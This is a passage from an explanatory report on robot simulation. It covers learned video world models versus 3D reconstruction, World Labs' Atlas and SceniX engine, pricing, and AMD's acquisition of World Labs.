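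An automatic judge could remove most of that cost. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* uses a vision-language model with a written scoring guide as the judge. The model's scores for eight policies over 4,188 runs correlated at 0.989 with the RoboArena results.

Chen and colleagues say they tested only whether the model ranks policies correctly, not whether it predicts their actual success rates. They also tested only one kind of arm, working at a table.

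### The dispute over explicit 3D

Yunzhu Li complains about vanishing objects, and says more broadly in StationLM's transcript that a simulated world has to stay consistent over space, time, viewpoints and different kinds of interaction. Bardhan, Sivic and Petrik (2026) likewise write in *DepthWorld* that current video models produce images that look correct individually but don't form a consistent 3D world.

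His own laboratory has shown that the vanishing can be avoided, at least in a model trained on hours of one task in one place. The objection applies more strongly to a general model that has to handle new scenes, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't handle a starting image too different from its training data.

Supporters of video models reply that nobody has to model each scene and that the video models improve with data. The amount of work saved depends on the model. Runway's model needs only images of a new scene, because it has already learned from a huge amount of video. Interactive World Simulator replaces the modelling with the six hours of recording and 18 hours of training, which the team has to repeat for each new task.

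These simulators may improve with more data, but this has hardly been measured. Runway expects its model to become more accurate with more data and computing power, but it tested only one version. Yixuan Wang and colleagues leave the effect of more data to future work. The best evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who trained their video model further on about 100 real attempts at each task. After more reinforcement learning, success at closing the drawer rose to 95 percent.

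A simulator learned from video can also capture effects that nobody thought to model. In the office-kitchen example from *Physical AI*, the rebuilt drawer opened easily because the simulation lacked whatever made the real one stick. A video model trained on recordings of the real drawer could learn that it sticks, even if nobody knew why.

Simulators learned from video give a team less control than physics simulators do. World Labs can set a box's friction to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and train a policy with each. A video model has no friction setting, so a team that wants slippery boxes has to record some, and can't easily tell how wide a range of friction its policy has trained on. An ordinary video model also doesn't provide the exact positions and contact forces that make rewards and teacher policies so effective in a physics simulator.

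That control probably justifies the work of building a reconstruction for a factory with one difficult task and expensive failures. A video model is already more practical for comparing general-purpose policies in hundreds of kitchens, provided that the policies differ by more than a few points.

### How the approaches are merging

Many recent systems combine features of both approaches. 3D World Simulator learns all its motion from data, but it produces splats, so users can place the predicted objects in a scanned room and add an exact model of a robot arm. *GWM* (2025), an earlier system unrelated to Runway's similarly named model, also uses a network to predict how a scene made of splats will change when a robot acts.

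PointWorld, which Fei-Fei Li co-wrote, predicts how points in 3D space move. According to RoboPapers, it makes a prediction in a tenth of a second, and a real robot arm has used it to push objects, handle soft ones and use tools, from a single image and without demonstrations. The robot simulates several possible actions and chooses the one with the best predicted result, so it doesn't need a separately trained policy.

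Other researchers are adding 3D information to ordinary video models. Bardhan and colleagues trained one to predict depth along with colour. They had to recalculate the camera positions in the DROID recordings, because a model can't learn accurate geometry from badly calibrated cameras. Hugging Face's *SyncWorld* page demonstrates a video model that estimates how the camera and robot are positioned from a short clip of the arm moving each joint in turn. This is a small real-to-sim step that uses a clip instead of a scan.

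Physics-based simulators, conversely, are moving toward learning. PhysTwin keeps Newton's laws but learns thousands of spring stiffnesses from video. Yunzhu Li expects his own simulator to rely more on learning over time. He told Casado that a model doesn't have to be "physics only or learning only" but can be "somewhere in the middle".

World Labs may build such a model itself. In the same talk, Li described a single model that could either take actions as input and predict what happens next, serving as a simulator, or output actions, serving as a policy. Fei-Fei Li said the World Labs and SceniX teams had already started discussing an action-conditioned model.

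## Atlas, customers and the sale to AMD

On September 1, 2026, five weeks after it published the robot results, World Labs announced Atlas, a model that turns ordinary photographs and video into 3D scenes. It released Atlas more widely on November 12. Atlas matters for robots mainly because it could greatly speed up recording a scene, the first step in rebuilding a task.

### From photographs to a 3D scene

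Atlas takes images and the position and direction of the camera for each one. If the images overlap, software can usually work out the camera positions by finding the same objects in several of them. Atlas can then generate images from new positions and produce depth maps, which record the distance to the surface at each pixel.

A depth map is enough to place a pixel in space. Suppose a pixel lies u pixels to the right of the image's centre and v pixels below it, the camera's focal length is f pixels, and the depth is d. Measured to the right of the camera, below it and in front of it, the surface is at

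(ud/f, vd/f, d).

If f is 1,000, u is 200, v is 0 and d is 2 metres, the surface is 40 centimetres to the right and 2 metres ahead. The camera's position and direction determine where that point is in the room. Repeating this for every pixel gives a cloud of points. Atlas fills the remaining gaps and converts the cloud into Gaussian splats.

Photographs alone don't determine the size of a scene, because a doll's house photographed from close up can look the same as a real house. PolaRiS gets the scale from a printed marker board, but World Labs doesn't explain how it sets the scale in its robot scenes. If a scene is 2 percent too large, a socket 80 centimetres from the robot ends up 16 millimetres too far away.

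Atlas also invents whatever the photographs don't show. In one example, it generates an aerial view from a single ground-level photo, reproducing the garden in the photo and making up everything around it. With a second photo, it also reproduces the neighbouring cottage accurately, and with a third, the main house. World Labs says that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction and that Atlas can use more than a hundred.

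### Two rooms from 48 frames

For its robotics demonstration, World Labs filmed two large indoor spaces with a phone and used 24 frames from each video. Different kinds of simulated robots then moved through the rebuilt spaces along different paths. At each point on a path, Atlas generated the colour and depth images that the robot's cameras would record.

The robots in this demonstration only moved around. World Labs doesn't report sending a real robot along the same paths to compare the images, though that would have been a fairly easy test.

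Atlas could still solve a problem for SceniX, whose dense capture Yunzhu Li had called heavy. With Atlas, a customer might film a warehouse on a phone and send in the video, so no one from World Labs would have to visit.

The total saving depends on scanning's share of the work, a figure World Labs hasn't published. If a reconstruction took an engineer ten days, three of them for scanning, cutting the scanning to an hour would still leave about seven days of estimating friction, fitting the stiffness of the cables and checking the result against real recordings.

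Generating every camera image with Atlas would also be expensive. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) describes a faster variant that produces up to 15 images a second and mentions robot navigation as a possible use. The variant needs a powerful cloud graphics processor and is "not cheap" compared with ordinary rendering. At that speed, 2,000 trials of 15 seconds each would take more than eight hours for a single camera, and a million training attempts would take almost 4,200 hours. Frameboy lets the user move only the camera, so a robot couldn't push objects in it. For handling objects, it probably makes more sense to use Atlas once to build the scene and then render the splats with ordinary software.

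### Surfaces that no camera saw

Surfaces that Atlas invents are a risk when a robot has to touch them. Suppose nobody photographs the gap between a refrigerator and the wall, and Atlas makes it 6 centimetres wide when the real gap is 3. A robot that only drives past won't be affected. But a policy could learn to reach into the simulated gap with a gripper 5 centimetres wide, and the real gripper would hit the refrigerator.

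World Labs' accuracy tests don't measure this problem, because Atlas predicts a 3D position for every pixel in the input images and the tests therefore cover only surfaces that a camera saw. World Labs reports an average error of about 2.5 percent of the distance across seven collections of scenes, compared with 2.9 percent for the best of five other models. On DTU, a collection of small objects scanned in a laboratory, the error was about 0.9 percent, or 5 millimetres at a distance of 60 centimetres. An error that size might be fine for a wall or a shelf, but it is ten times the half-millimetre clearance in the earlier test-tube example.

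Software could separate the surfaces that a camera saw from those that Atlas invented, though World Labs doesn't mention any such check. If a point lies inside one of the original images and its distance from the camera matches the depth there, the camera saw it. If the point is farther away, something was blocking the view. An engineer could then photograph any unseen surface that the robot will touch. Atlas could invent the rest of the room in many different ways, which would be a useful form of domain randomization.

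Atlas can also show a moving scene from new angles using footage from three to five ordinary cameras. This might help with soft objects, since PhysTwin needs three depth cameras to record how a toy bends. But if a hand hides one of the toy's legs and Atlas generates the leg's motion, the fitting program would adjust the springs to match motion that no camera recorded.

### Atlas and the July results

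World Labs has not said which parts of the July results, if any, used Atlas. It did not mention the model in its July post. It wrote that the engine combines robot simulation with "spatially coherent environments generated by world models", which could mean Marble, an early version of Atlas or another model.

SceniX had belonged to World Labs for only a week at that point. According to StationLM, Fei-Fei Li told Casado that SceniX's technology was "fairly contained" and that she would not rush to merge the two companies' code or teams. The July results therefore probably came mostly from SceniX's own work, perhaps with some scenes from Marble, which SceniX was already using.

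In September, World Labs made a modest claim about handling objects, saying that Atlas "aids in building" simulations of rigid, jointed and soft objects from a few casual recordings. The SceniX engine provides the physics and trains the policies. World Labs gave no success rates for these simulations and no comparison with a physical robot, so Atlas doesn't yet add evidence that the July results apply to more tasks.

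### What customers get

World Labs provides the simulated environment and the software around it, and its customers provide the robots. Some customers want only the simulation, for testing. Others want a robot that can do a particular task, and for these the team also trains a policy. Yunzhu Li says in StationLM's transcript that the customers' robots include single arms, pairs of arms and arms on wheels, with anything from simple grippers to more complicated hands.

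World Labs says the engine works with any robot or policy, and that a customer can reuse a reconstructed task when it buys new hardware. This is plausible for the software, since loading a different arm into a simulator is routine. But a physical check done with the old hardware may not hold for the new. A gripper with softer fingers will hold a cable differently, so someone should replay real recordings with that gripper before trusting the scores. World Labs has not yet demonstrated this reuse, since it showed each task on only one kind of robot.

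The first targets are warehouses, laboratories and electronics assembly, where Fei-Fei Li says SceniX has been working with industrial partners. The July demonstrations, which involved packing boxes, moving test tubes and plugging in cables, fit these markets.

Yunzhu Li favors starting there because companies can control part of the environment. Car factories keep almost everything fixed, and robots have worked in them for decades. A warehouse operator can choose the lighting and the shelves but not every object that arrives. Robot makers have almost no control over a home. In the earlier box-packing example, fixing the lighting, the camera position and the robot's starting pose would cut the number of combinations from 15,625 to 125.

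Fei-Fei Li also argues that a specialised robot may do one job better than a humanoid, because the human body is a compromise that copes with many situations. This favours an engine that can simulate many kinds of robots over one designed for humanoids.

### The Lightwheel project

World Labs had worked on robot evaluation before it bought SceniX. World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025) describes a project with Lightwheel, which makes simulation software and simulated objects for robots. Lightwheel wanted to test general-purpose robot models in many places, but building each place by hand was slow.

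Marble turns as little as one 360-degree photograph into a room made of splats. The team converts the room to a format that Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, can load. Lightwheel then adds a robot, a task and its own objects, which already have physical properties. The finished scene can be part of RoboFinals, Lightwheel's system for comparing robot models.

The division of labour is sensible because Marble supplies the surroundings, where an invented cupboard usually does no harm, while Lightwheel supplies the objects that the robot has to handle. The companies wanted digital cousins of each room rather than exact copies.

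World Labs says that Marble cut the time to create an environment from weeks to minutes. The saving may be smaller compared with other recent methods, since PolaRiS usually rebuilds a scene in less than an hour. World Labs also doesn't compare scores in these rooms with scores on physical robots, and the first PolaRiS tests showed that realistic-looking scenes don't guarantee correct rankings. The project shows that Marble's scenes work in a standard robot simulator, which is useful, but it isn't evidence for the July claims about prediction.

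### Customers, prices and outside tests

World Labs has not named a customer for the SceniX engine or published a price. It calls the July tasks "customer-inspired", which suggests that they resemble customers' work but not that any customer has deployed the policies. Lightwheel is a named partner, but its project used Marble a year before Atlas came out and did not involve the SceniX engine. No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of the engine.

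The price matters because the engine competes with ordinary testing. Suppose an hour of robot time, including someone to reset the objects, costs $50. The 3,200 trials a team needs to tell a checkpoint with a 90 percent success rate from one with a 92 percent rate would then cost about $5,300 per checkpoint. A $10,000 reconstruction would pay for itself after two checkpoints, but a $100,000 one would need 19. The savings depend on the simulator reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points, which World Labs has not shown it can do.

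It's also unclear how a new customer would get access to the engine. World Labs wrote in July that any robotics team could now use it, but the post has no sign-up form or price list. By contrast, developers can connect their own software to Atlas. *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a tool called Viewfinder that rebuilds a scene from overlapping photos and exports it as splats. On its home page, World Labs also offers a tool that turns splats into meshes, which the company advertises for games and interactive environments. A robotics team could use both tools to build the surroundings for a simulation, but it would have to supply the physics and train the policies itself.

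### The sale to AMD

On September 28, 2026, World Labs signed an agreement to join AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia in AI processors. The price was $8.2 billion, according to Deutscher's *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (2026), and Telecompaper's *AMD completes World Labs takeover* describes the deal as all stock. World Labs expected it to close by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval. AMD said on November 16 that it had completed the purchase, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026).

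Before the sale, AMD had invested in World Labs in two funding rounds, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, and the two companies' engineers had worked together since 2025 on training and running World Labs' models on AMD's processors. Fei-Fei Li is now an executive vice president and chief scientist at AMD, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su. She continues to lead the World Labs team with Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall.

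World Labs did not mention SceniX, its founders or robots in the announcement of the sale. EconoTimes reports that the researchers will keep working on foundational models and that World Labs also works on robot learning and simulation, but does not report any plan for the engine.

AMD could provide computing power for the robotics work, which needs a lot of it for training and large-scale testing in simulation. But much robotics software depends on Nvidia. Isaac Sim, for example, which Lightwheel used, requires Nvidia's graphics processors. World Labs hasn't said what hardware the SceniX engine needs, so it isn't clear whether the sale will make the engine cheaper to run or force the team to rewrite parts of it.

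World Labs also says that it and AMD want to build "widely accessible open models". It has not promised to release any reconstructed tasks, but releasing even one, such as the cube handover, would let other laboratories build the same setup and check the rankings.

World Labs has said little publicly about the engine since July. Its *Research & Insights* had no new post devoted to robotics as of late November, and the September announcement of Atlas had only a short section on robots. Four months is not long in robotics, and the sale to AMD happened in the middle of that period. Work for SceniX's existing customers may well have continued in private. In the July talk, Fei-Fei Li described plans for a New York office, with robots there and in San Francisco that engineers could operate remotely to test the system.
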